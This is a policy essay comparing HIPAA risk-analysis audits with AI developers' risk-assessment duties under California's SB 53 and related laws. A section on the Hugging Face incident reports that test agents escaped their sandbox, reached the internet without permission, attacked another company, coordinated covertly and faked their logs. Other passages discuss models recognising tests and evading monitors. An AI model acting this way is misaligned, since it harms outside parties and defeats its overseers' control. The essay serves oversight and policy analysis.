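Other organisations sent template policy manuals from outside suppliers, with no evidence that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice. An AI developer could do the same with a competitor's published framework, or with the assessment of its own previous model, changing only the name. A reader can test for this by covering up the names. If the reader can't then tell which model the text describes from the tools it can use or its test results, the developer probably hasn't assessed that model. Shared wording becomes a problem when a developer copies findings as well as definitions. Using the same definition of a dangerous capability makes developers easier to compare, and OCR encourages covered entities to start from its model privacy notice.

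Health care providers also commonly sent records of a security company's work without an analysis explaining why they needed that work. Some organisations believed that buying a security product satisfied the whole Security Rule. Many relied on outside firms to do the analysis, and OCR found that these firms often failed to meet the requirements too. An AI developer could similarly send a contract for a month of adversarial testing and a description of a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. Both might reduce risk, but without an analysis the office couldn't tell whether the testers had tried the most dangerous kinds of misuse, or whether the filter also covers the version that the developer's own employees use.

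Many analyses had no likelihoods, impacts or ratings, so nobody could use them to decide which problems to fix first. An AI developer's analysis would have the same flaw if it listed safeguards under headings such as "biological misuse" and "loss of control", then called each risk acceptable without assessing its likelihood or impact. Even if the developer can't estimate a probability reliably, it can explain what evidence led it to call a risk low and what test result would have changed its mind.

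Vague policies often accompany missing ratings. Adam Greene, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told a HIPAA conference that a promise to "manage risk to an acceptable level" was not enough for OCR, which wanted to know what level was acceptable, which employees had which roles, and how often they reviewed the risks. He said "continually" was not a good enough answer to the last question. A developer that promises "ongoing monitoring" in its AI framework has the same problem, because nobody can show that it missed a review if the framework never states when one is due.

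OCR also looked for updates after a security incident or a change in an organisation's systems, and often found none. One organisation adopted an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 and never updated it. An AI developer's assessment can go out of date much faster, such as when the developer connects the model to the internet or lets it work unattended for longer. The office could compare the date of the assessment with the dates of those changes.

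Finally, organisations often failed to follow their own written procedures for risk analysis. This failure would be the most useful sign under the American state AI laws, because they largely hold a developer to its own framework. If a developer's framework commits it to an outside test before release, and the testers' report is dated a week after release, the office can see the violation without expertise in AI.

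### What the documents could not show

The desk auditors judged only what organisations sent them, so they were much better at recognising a bad risk analysis than at confirming a good one. They could see that an analysis had no ratings, or that it contradicted the policy attached to it. But if a clinic wrote that all its laptops were encrypted, the auditors' only evidence was that statement or, at best, a screenshot.

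The grades could therefore be too high or too low. Grades that are too high are harder to discover, because the organisations that receive them have no reason to complain. Some of the 16 organisations that did well on risk analysis may have been less secure than their documents suggested.

On-site visits could have shown how often this happened. OCR planned comprehensive on-site audits for early 2017, and McGraw said they might include organisations that had already had a desk audit. Later that year, HIPAA Journal (2017) reported that OCR had postponed them, perhaps until 2018. The report OCR published covers only desk audits, so it does not compare what organisations sent with what a visitor would have found. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, later recommended that the audits also cover physical and technical safeguards.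 As of December 2024, HHS reported that OCR had begun auditing another 50 organisations on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware.

A regulator who reads an AI developer's assessment faces the same difficulty. The developer might report that its model failed tasks related to biological weapons. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or no access to the tools that a determined user would have. The regulator could spot poor testing only if the developer described the test in detail. California's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries, so it is in a weaker position than OCR's desk auditors were.

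Documents are also a poor guide to what an assessment left out. Zinethia Clemmons, who directed OCR's audit programme, told the same conference as Greene that organisations were "not accounting for all their [e-PHI]". Some had submitted security reviews that covered only certified record systems. An auditor can notice that kind of gap when the scope is written in the document, but can't tell from the document alone that the people who wrote it forgot a server.

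## Setting the scope of the assessment

HIPAA's risk analysis starts with finding the data, because an organisation can't rate the risk of something it forgot to list. In its audit report, the HHS Office for Civil Rights calls identifying all of an organisation's ePHI the "foundation" of the analysis. A clinic might begin with its record system and then follow the data to the scanner that stores images, the contractor that sends the bills, the nurses' laptops and the backup drive.

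### Hospitals that stopped at the record system

Some organisations that failed on scope in the 2016 and 2017 audits had done real work. A federal programme that gives hospitals and doctors incentives to use certified electronic record systems requires them to do a security risk analysis. When OCR asked for evidence of risk management, organisations that had any commonly sent the documents they kept for this programme. OCR judged these documents incomplete because the programme's analysis covers only the ePHI that an organisation creates or keeps in its certified system. A hospital could do that analysis very well without considering the patient data in its email or on its scanners.

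The programme told participants to analyse risk as the Security Rule requires, so the two analyses used the same method and differed only in what they covered. A manager who had met one federal requirement could easily assume that the same document would meet the other. An auditor who checked only for threats, likelihoods and ratings would have found them all.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a system card, which describes the model that customers use. Employees may run a version of that model with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers. If a regulator asks about the risks of internal use and the developer sends the system card, the card may not cover the version employees use, even if it describes the customer version accurately.

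### A photocopier and a university centre

OCR's settlement with Affinity Health Plan shows how much an organisation can overlook. Affinity returned several leased photocopiers without erasing their hard drives, which held ePHI. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with Affinity, this exposed the data of up to 344,579 people. HHS also found that Affinity had left the drives out of its risk analysis. Affinity paid $1,215,780 and agreed to try to get the drives back. It also had to analyse the risks to "all electronic equipment and systems controlled, owned or leased" by the company, as quoted in Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Settles with Affinity Health Plan over Photocopier Security Breach* (2013). That wording is useful because it doesn't depend on what an employee thinks of as a computer. Someone listing "IT systems" could easily miss a photocopier that would show up in the lease payments.

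The University of Massachusetts (UMass) left one of its centres out of scope after wrongly deciding that HIPAA did not cover it. McDonald Hopkins' *UMass HIPAA settlement highlights importance of proper designation when electing hybrid status* explains that an organisation that does only some health care can become a "hybrid entity", which must state in writing which of its parts the law covers. In June 2013, malware at the centre exposed the ePHI of about 1,670 people, according to JD Supra. Hunton's *HHS Announces HIPAA Settlement with UMass* reports that the university had not put HIPAA policies in place at the centre, lacked firewalls, and did no accurate and thorough risk analysis until September 2015. UMass paid $650,000 and agreed to analyse the risks to the whole organisation.

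Both organisations settled "potential" violations, so no court tested OCR's findings. The two mistakes call for different remedies. A better equipment list would have helped Affinity but done little for UMass, which would probably have left the centre's computers off the list because it believed HIPAA did not apply to them.

### What an AI developer would have to list

A clinic can check whether each device holds patient data. An AI developer has to check more than that, because a model can do harm by acting as well as by leaking. The developer has to find every place where a capable model can act and every place where somebody could steal or alter one.

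That produces a list of at least seven kinds of items: unreleased models, training runs, test environments, AI agents working inside the company (with their permissions), stored model weights, contractors with access, and later changes to a model. The table compares this list with the text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. New York and Illinois follow the same template.

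| Item | What SB 53 reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The framework must cover risk from internal use of any model above 10^26 operations | Models below that size, however capable |
| Training runs | "Catastrophic risk" includes risk from developing a model | No listed subject deals with the run itself, and a half-trained model may not have reached 10^26 operations |
| Test environments | Internal use probably includes tests, though the act doesn't define it | No duty to say which environments exist or which safeguards are off |
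| Internal agents and permissions | The framework must cover models that get around oversight | No duty to list agents or what they can reach |
| Stored weights | The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights | The theft of weights is not in itself a reportable incident unless somebody is hurt |
| Contractors | The developer must secure unreleased weights against outsiders | Contractors have no duties of their own, and giving them a model to develop or evaluate doesn't count as deploying it |
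| Later modifications | Further training counts towards 10^26 operations, and a "substantially modified" release needs a new report | The developer's own framework says what counts as substantial |

SB 53 therefore touches on every item on the list but never requires the developer to write the list down. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. The state receives a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. If a developer never assesses one of its test environments, it has nothing to summarise about that environment, and the state has no way to notice the omission.

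In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that a company has a reason to assess less when it has to report only what it assesses and no law sets a minimum for the assessment.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply once a provider places a model on the market. This is the main limit on scope in the European Union, because a developer could argue that the duties don't cover a model it never releases, or that model's training run, test environments and weights. The White House accord covers training as well as deployment, so it should cover unreleased models. But the six companies have until the end of January 2027 to set their minimum standards, and each could define the scope differently.

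### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved several items on the list: an unreleased model, a test environment, and agents that could reach more than OpenAI intended.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. The agents gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also investigated it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it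 on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own role five days later.

OpenAI's fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI admits that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. Its software for detecting signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning monitored many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests.

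OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. But the company had a relevant safeguard and had not applied it where a capable model was running with its other protections off. The hospitals that analysed only their certified record systems had a similar gap.

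The agents also found ways to pass messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone. An assessor who looked at each test separately could have judged them all safe. A useful inventory would therefore record what its items share, such as an internal service that many tests depend on.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests. The people leading the repair did not know how significant the earlier messages were. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should, in hindsight, have led to a faster response. Whatever OpenAI had believed when it built the test environment, if it had updated its assessment in June, it would have had to treat escape as something that had already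 happened.

### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

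OpenAI's own accounts support part of this. It did not run its monitors on the test, so it was not overseeing the test constantly. But in July OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated", and it says it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI does not concede in either account that it misled anyone or knew the environment was unsafe.

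The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July, and it linked them to Hugging Face the next day. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is the state's report of what OpenAI said, and the state and OpenAI may define losing control differently.

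### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

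Arnold and Llerena checked whether the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three states. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it could qualify only as deception of the developer. That category covers deception only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports their reading. The exclusion applies to tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks.

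The evidence of deception has also become stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI and METR published their findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so the case for a report is stronger now than at the hearing.

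The condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. But a regulator could reasonably find that stealing test answers shows little about the chance of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines. Arnold and Llerena object to making a developer settle such questions before reporting, since an incident report should help the government find out whether a model deceived anyone and how much the risk has grown.

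OpenAI disclosed the attack to the European AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. The act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, although the version DLA Piper (2025) quotes includes "serious harm to property or the environment" with no monetary minimum.

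In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). With a lower reporting threshold, the state would learn of more incidents after they happen, but the change would not by itself make developers assess more of their test environments beforehand. SB 53 already required OpenAI's framework to cover internal use and models that get around oversight, so the danger was within the law's scope even though the incident was not reportable.

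### A definition or an inventory

A legislature can set the scope of an assessment with a legal definition, as SB 53 mostly does. Or it can require the developer to keep an inventory of its models and where they run, and let a regulator inspect that inventory.

The main advantage of a definition is that it is predictable. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it has to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on revenue or computing power makes coverage fairly easy for a company to predict, and it spares small companies the cost of finding out that they have no duties. A regulator can also apply it with few staff.

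The drawback is that legislators have to choose the words before they know what will go wrong, and a company can then arrange its work to fall outside them. It might keep a model slightly below 10^26 operations, or decide that a few hundred employees using a model is not "extensive" internal use. Or it might make an honest mistake, as UMass apparently did, and never assess a whole part of its business.

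An inventory would require less foresight. For each model and test environment, it could record who is responsible, what the model can reach, which safeguards are off, what monitoring is running, and when somebody last assessed it. The entry for OpenAI's July test would have shown that the model had reduced safeguards and no monitoring of its reasoning. Somebody would have had to fix the gap or sign off on leaving it. The entry would not have revealed the unknown software flaws, so the agents might still have escaped, but OpenAI would probably have noticed sooner.

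Keeping such a record would take a lot of work. A large developer starts and stops so many experiments that a complete list could be out of date within a day. A rule could reduce the work by letting developers list routine experiments as a group and requiring separate entries only for experiments in which a model has its safeguards off or can reach outside systems. Deciding what counts as routine would bring back some of the problems of a definition, but on a smaller scale.

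Security is a more serious problem, because a document showing where a company stores its model weights and which agents have the widest permissions would be very useful to a thief. The regulator could read it on the developer's premises without taking a copy, a condition Illinois will let developers impose on their auditors. The regulator would also need staff who understand the document, which California's Office of Emergency Services may not have.

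A definition is a good way to choose which companies have duties, because a company needs to know in advance whether it has them. For the scope of the assessment within those companies, the broad wording of Affinity's settlement is a better model. It covers everything the company controls, owns or leases, and the inventory lists what that includes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". With an inventory, the state could at least check whether an assessment exists for each item.

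The inventory could itself be incomplete. To check, an inspector needs to compare it with records that the company keeps for other reasons. At Affinity, these would have been the records of lease payments for the photocopiers. At an AI developer, they would include bills for computing time, contractors' invoices and the list of accounts that agents use to log in. If the bills show that a cluster of chips ran for three weeks in May and the inventory has no entry for it, the inspector can ask what was running there.

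## Estimating likelihood and harm

An inventory shows where things could go wrong. To decide which problems to fix first, an organisation also has to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Many of the risk analyses in the 2016 and 2017 audits had no such estimates. Even when an analysis has them, the reader may learn very little, because HIPAA allows an organisation to write "medium" with no further detail.

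HHS based its guidance partly on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes security guidelines for government computer systems. The guidance still cites NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which NIST withdrew in September 2012. The replacement, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), has scales and tables for turning an organisation's judgments into ratings. Clinics and hospitals don't have to follow it, but it is the fullest official account of the method.

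### One risk, step by step

Suppose a clinic keeps the only copy of its patient records on a basement server, and a nearby river has flooded the street twice in the past thirty years.

The flood is the threat. HHS divides threats into natural ones, human ones (careless staff as well as thieves) and environmental ones such as power failures. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the threat do damage, here the lack of a second copy beyond the flood's reach. A missing policy can be a vulnerability too. The clinic needs to write down both the threat and the vulnerability, because a flood is a risk to the records only if a weakness exposes them to it.

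The clinic then looks at the safeguards it already has. On NIST's scale for vulnerabilities, a weakness still rates "high" when the repair is planned but not in place, and "very low" only when the organisation has made the repair, assessed it and found that it works. The clinic therefore can't claim the lowest rating if it owns a pump that nobody has ever switched on.

The assessor next estimates likelihood, which NIST splits into the chance that the event happens and the chance that it does harm if it happens. Both need a time period, since "unlikely" could refer to this month or this century. For attacks, the assessor considers what the attackers want, what they can do and whom they target. For accidents and natural events, the assessor can use past frequency. Two floods in thirty years is one every fifteen years, which is "very low" on NIST's scale because it is rarer than once in ten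 years. A flood would almost certainly ruin the server. NIST's table combines those two ratings into an overall likelihood of "low".

HIPAA requires organisations to protect data against threats they can reasonably anticipate, and HHS says their likelihood estimates will influence which threats those are. A clinic that underestimates the likelihood of a flood therefore reduces its legal duty to prepare for one.

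The clinic can describe impact in words, numbers or both. Losing every record would leave it unable to do its main job, an impact NIST rates as "high".

Finally, the clinic combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk, and the methods in the two federal documents can give different results. In NIST's table, a low likelihood and a high impact make a low risk. HHS suggests that an organisation could average the two. On NIST's ten-point scale "low" is 2 and "high" is 8, so the average is 5, which is "moderate". A clinic that didn't want to pay for a second server could use the table and cite federal guidance in support. Whichever method it uses, it has to document the risk level and list what it will do about the risk.

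A more serious problem is that the scale doesn't separate unlikely events from extremely unlikely ones. A clinic on a hill that expects a flood once in 10,000 years would get the same ratings as the clinic by the river. This may not matter much in health care, where most losses are fairly common, but it matters a great deal for AI, because a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident and a one-in-a-million chance would both start out as "very low".

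NIST also doubts that pairing each threat with one vulnerability, as HHS asks, always works well. Serious harm often takes several steps, and some weaknesses become dangerous only after an attacker has exploited others. NIST suggests describing whole scenarios instead. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents first had to get internet access and then find a way into another company's systems. A list of pairs would have put those steps on separate lines and might have rated each one low risk.

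### What the government's free tool does

HHS offers smaller practices a free Windows program called the Security Risk Assessment Tool, published by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). According to ONC's *Security Risk Assessment Tool v3.6.1 User Guide* (2026), the user answers multiple-choice questions in seven sections, on subjects such as staff access, vendors and backups. After each section, the user ticks the vulnerabilities that apply from a list, then separately rates the likelihood and impact of the threats linked to each one as low, moderate or high.

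The definitions of those ratings are loose. A moderate likelihood is "a significant chance of occurrence" and a high one is "a probable chance". Two managers at the riverside clinic could rate the same flood differently, and no one could tell from the definitions which was right. NIST warns that this will happen unless an organisation defines each level clearly or gives examples, and it recommends writing the reason for each rating next to it.

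The program also produces an easily misread "risk score", which is the percentage of multiple-choice answers it has marked for review. Suppose two practices each answer 100 questions. One has a single bad answer, because it has no backups, and scores 1%. The other has ten small gaps in its paperwork and scores 10%. The first practice has the lower score, but it could lose all its data in a single failure.

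ONC states that using its risk assessment tool does not make an organisation compliant. The tool's questions cover common risks, so a practice that knows of an unusual one has to add it. ONC's download page, *Security Risk Assessment Tool*, describes a new reminder in the current version (3.7) that the survey alone may not find every risk. This version also has a question about whether the assessment covers every place where the practice keeps ePHI.

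Nobody outside the practice checks the answers, because they stay on the practice's computer. The program has fields for each repair, the person responsible and the due date, but ONC makes them optional because a practice may keep its repair plan elsewhere. In version 3.6 and later, a supervisor can confirm that a section's answers are accurate, and the program saves the supervisor's user name and the date. This helps an investigator find out who approved the answers, but not whether the supervisor checked them, since approval takes one click.

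The tool is still worth using, because a practice that answers honestly will probably discover things it had never considered, and it can attach scans and test results as evidence. But a finished report looks much the same whether or not the practice did any of that.

### Eight laptops or "medium"

Suppose a hospital group has 400 unencrypted laptops, loses 2% of them in a typical year, and keeps about 500 patient records on each. Its expected loss is

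400 × 0.02 = 8 laptops a year, and 8 × 500 = 4,000 records a year.

Another group with the same laptops writes "Lost devices: medium". This would fit NIST's scale, on which an accident is moderately likely if it happens one to ten times a year. But "medium" would fit both a group that loses one laptop a year and exposes 500 records and a group that loses ten and exposes 5,000.

The group with the numbers can work out what a repair is worth. If encryption costs $50 a laptop, the group would pay $20,000 to protect about 4,000 records in the first year alone, or $5 a record. It can also check whether the repair has worked, because once it has encrypted 380 of the laptops, it should lose an unencrypted one only every two or three years. The other group could have the same "medium" rating on file before and after this work.

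Later losses can also show that the numbers were wrong. If the true rate is 2% and the losses are unrelated, the group will lose between 3 and 14 laptops in about 97% of years. If it loses 20 next year, the estimate was almost certainly too low, or something has changed.

A careful reader would have other questions about the estimate. A burglar might take thirty laptops from one office, so a bad year could be much worse than the range suggests. Several laptops may hold the same patient's record, in which case fewer than 4,000 people would be affected. "Exposed" means only that somebody could read the records, and most thieves probably want the laptop rather than the records. The 2% presumably leaves out losses that staff never reported. The group can investigate each of these points and correct the figure, whereas it is hard to know where to start correcting a rating of "medium".

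### What 300 clean runs can support

Hospitals lose laptops often enough to estimate the rate from past losses, but an AI developer often has to estimate the rate of something it has never seen. Suppose a developer gives its model access to email and files and tests it on 300 office tasks, and the model never does anything unsafe, such as deleting files without permission. The developer wants to report that the risk is negligible.

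If the model acts unsafely in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that 300 runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher *p*, so 1% is the "95% upper bound" on the rate. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, here 3/300.

The true rate could be far below 1%, or even zero. But the test doesn't rule out a 1% rate, which would mean 100 unsafe acts a day if customers run the model 10,000 times a day. One unsafe act among the 300 runs would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

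Suppose the developer wants to claim that there will be fewer than one unsafe act a year. At 10,000 runs a day, customers will make 3.65 million runs a year, so the bound has to be below 1 in 3.65 million. That takes about 3 × 3.65 million, or 11 million, clean test runs, which is as many runs as customers will make in three years.

Even these figures depend on two assumptions. One is that the runs are independent. If the developer wrote only ten tasks and ran each thirty times, and the model does much the same thing whenever it sees the same task, then the developer has effectively tested ten situations, and the upper bound for ten clean results is about 26%.

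The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A test made of well-defined office tasks is weak evidence of how the model will behave when a customer gives it contradictory instructions and leaves it unattended overnight. It is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that work rather than picking them at random. NIST notes that they also change their methods in response to safeguards.

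This second assumption fails if a model can tell when somebody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 runs show how it behaves with customers, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%. If the model recognises every test, the developer learns only how it behaves under observation, even from 11 million tests. The developer may not know which tests the model recognised, so it can't simply discard them.

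A developer can make a better estimate by breaking the question into parts. Suppose that unsafe acts happen at most 100 times a day, that a monitor misses 1% of them, and that one in 1,000 of the missed acts does serious harm. Serious harm would then happen at most about once every three years. The developer can test the monitor separately by staging unsafe acts. If it catches all of 300, the share it misses is probably no more than about 1%. Multiplying these numbers is the weak point, because a model that hides its behaviour from testers may also hide it from the monitor, which would then miss a far larger share of real acts than of staged ones. Even so, readers of an assessment in this form can see which number to challenge.

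### What developers' frameworks leave out

Few developers have published anything this explicit in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), scoring them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

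On the part about analysing and evaluating risk, the median score was 17% and the best was OpenAI's 28%. A framework that combined the best answer any developer gave to each question would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts, compared with 75% on governance. Developers could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but copying would help much less with estimating risk.

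Stelling and colleagues think a developer should state the greatest risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, but none of the twelve developers did. The table gives examples of what the frameworks specified and what they left open.

| Developer | What the framework specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How probable such harm may be before it is unacceptable |
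| xAI | A limit for misuse: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | Any limit for loss of control |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent, with scenarios for each | What counts as reducing a risk to "moderate" |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels for protecting models, taken from the research organisation RAND | What "heightened risk of severe harm" means |
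| NVIDIA | A score that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability | How the score relates to any particular scenario |
| Cohere | Likelihood and severity of different harms, in words | Ratings for specific scenarios |

OpenAI's definition specifies how bad an outcome has to be but gives no probability. A company willing to accept a 1% yearly chance of that outcome could therefore publish the same definition as a company that would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

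Most frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, such as whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to build a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that this phrase describes the right concern but lacks the numbers a regulator would need to enforce it consistently. Capability is also only a proxy for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. If a model doubles a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory procedure, the danger still depends on how many people would try, what else they would need, and how often the developer's safeguards would stop them.

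A threshold also has to specify who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that frameworks often leave out whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, so a developer that tests only with novices may underestimate the risk.

The same paper criticises frameworks that compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with what people could do without AI. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the danger is about 2.6 times its original level, though nobody approved an increase of that size. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed for something similar. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little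 to the total risk.

These grades assess documents, and the graders acknowledge the limits of doing so. A developer's internal work may be better or worse than its framework promises. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at the right level. Anthropic's score is for an old version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed. SaferAI, where the graders worked, had also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

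Bengio and colleagues likewise report that the frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The two studies are only partly independent, since Malcolm Murray worked on both. Even a vague threshold can change a decision if the developer takes its own doubt seriously. Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

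In July 2026, a newer and broader review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave a slightly different ranking. It put OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. More tests are welcome, but they don't replace a stated estimate of how much risk the developer thinks remains.

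### Are the numbers false precision?

Many people who work on these risks would object to estimating their likelihood at all. A hospital can look up how many laptops it lost last year, but no comparable records exist for AI-assisted pandemics. An expert who puts the chance at 0.3% a year is guessing, and the decimal point makes the guess look like a measurement. Readers who see the figure in a summary may forget that it was a guess. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer a low number.

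NIST gives this objection some support. It says that a quantitative assessment is much less rigorous when subjective judgments are hidden in it or its values are very uncertain. It describes its own likelihood ratings as scores based on evidence and judgment, not probabilities in the strict sense.

But a developer that avoids numbers still has to guess how likely a harm is. When it calls a risk "low" and releases the model, it has decided that the probability is small enough, and the word makes that decision harder to examine than a number would. Uncertainty can also become a reason to leave a risk out. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere excluded the risk of autonomous AI partly because research on it was immature. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory. The research may well have been immature, which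 makes the risk harder to estimate but doesn't reduce it.

A developer can avoid false precision by stating how imprecise it is. NIST suggests giving a range instead of a single value. An entry in a developer's assessment might read:

> The chance that someone uses this model in a biological attack that kills more than 100 people within a year of release is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. The low figure assumes that laboratory skill remains the main obstacle, and the high figure assumes that the model removes most of that obstacle. In a trial, 4 of 20 beginners with the model completed a key procedure, compared with 1 of 20 without it. A larger trial will finish in March. If more than 40% of beginners with the model succeed, the developer will raise both figures.

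The estimate is clearly rough, since the high figure is fifty times the low one, but an outsider can argue with nearly every sentence of it. A statistician would point out that the trial is tiny, and that a difference at least this large in the model's favour would appear about one time in six even if the model had no effect. A biologist might say that the procedure isn't the hardest step. Either of them could persuade the developer to change the range, and a regulator could check in March whether it did.

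This reply works better for the evidence behind the headline figure than for the figure itself. If the developer puts the chance of an attack within a year at 1 in 1,000 and the year passes without one, it has learned almost nothing, because there would probably have been no attack even if the chance were 1 in 50. Experience can't correct such an estimate quickly. But beginners' success rates, the share of unsafe acts that a monitor misses, and the number of near misses in a month can all be checked often enough to show that an estimate was wrong.

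*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate likelihood and harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to a harm, with probabilities for how they depend on one another. New evidence about one factor updates the overall estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes converting companies' different thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research into common numerical minimums, and lists the evidence an auditor would need for each.

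A rule could require developers to report measured rates for the parts of the risk they can test, with the number of trials and the conditions, and to give a range, with reasons, for the chance of the final harm. It could also require them to name a result that would change the range. A regulator could then return an assessment that said only "low" as incomplete, without knowing the true probability. A sensible rule would probably not demand a single number for the chance of catastrophe, because developers would produce one just to comply, much as a small practice can produce a risk score without improving its security.

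## Acting on the findings and repeating the assessment

Estimating a risk well does not reduce it. HIPAA also requires an organisation to act on what it finds and to keep its safeguards and assessment up to date.

### From a finding to a working safeguard

Suppose the riverside clinic, which keeps its only copy of patient records on a basement server, decides that it needs a backup somewhere else. If nobody is assigned to order it, each doctor may assume that the practice manager has. If the manager is responsible but has no budget, the entry may stay marked "in progress" for years. A useful entry includes the manager's name, a $3,000 budget, a deadline, and what staff will do until then, such as moving the server upstairs.

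The clinic also needs proof that the backup works, since an invoice shows only that the clinic bought one. Somebody has to restore last month's records onto a spare computer and open them to find out whether the clinic could recover from a flood.

Some risk will remain, because a clinic with nightly backups can still lose a day's records. Someone has to accept that risk on the clinic's behalf, and it should be someone with the authority to pay for better protection, such as the senior partner. An investigator can later ask her about that choice. An outside IT contractor's signature means little, because the contractor had no power to spend the money.

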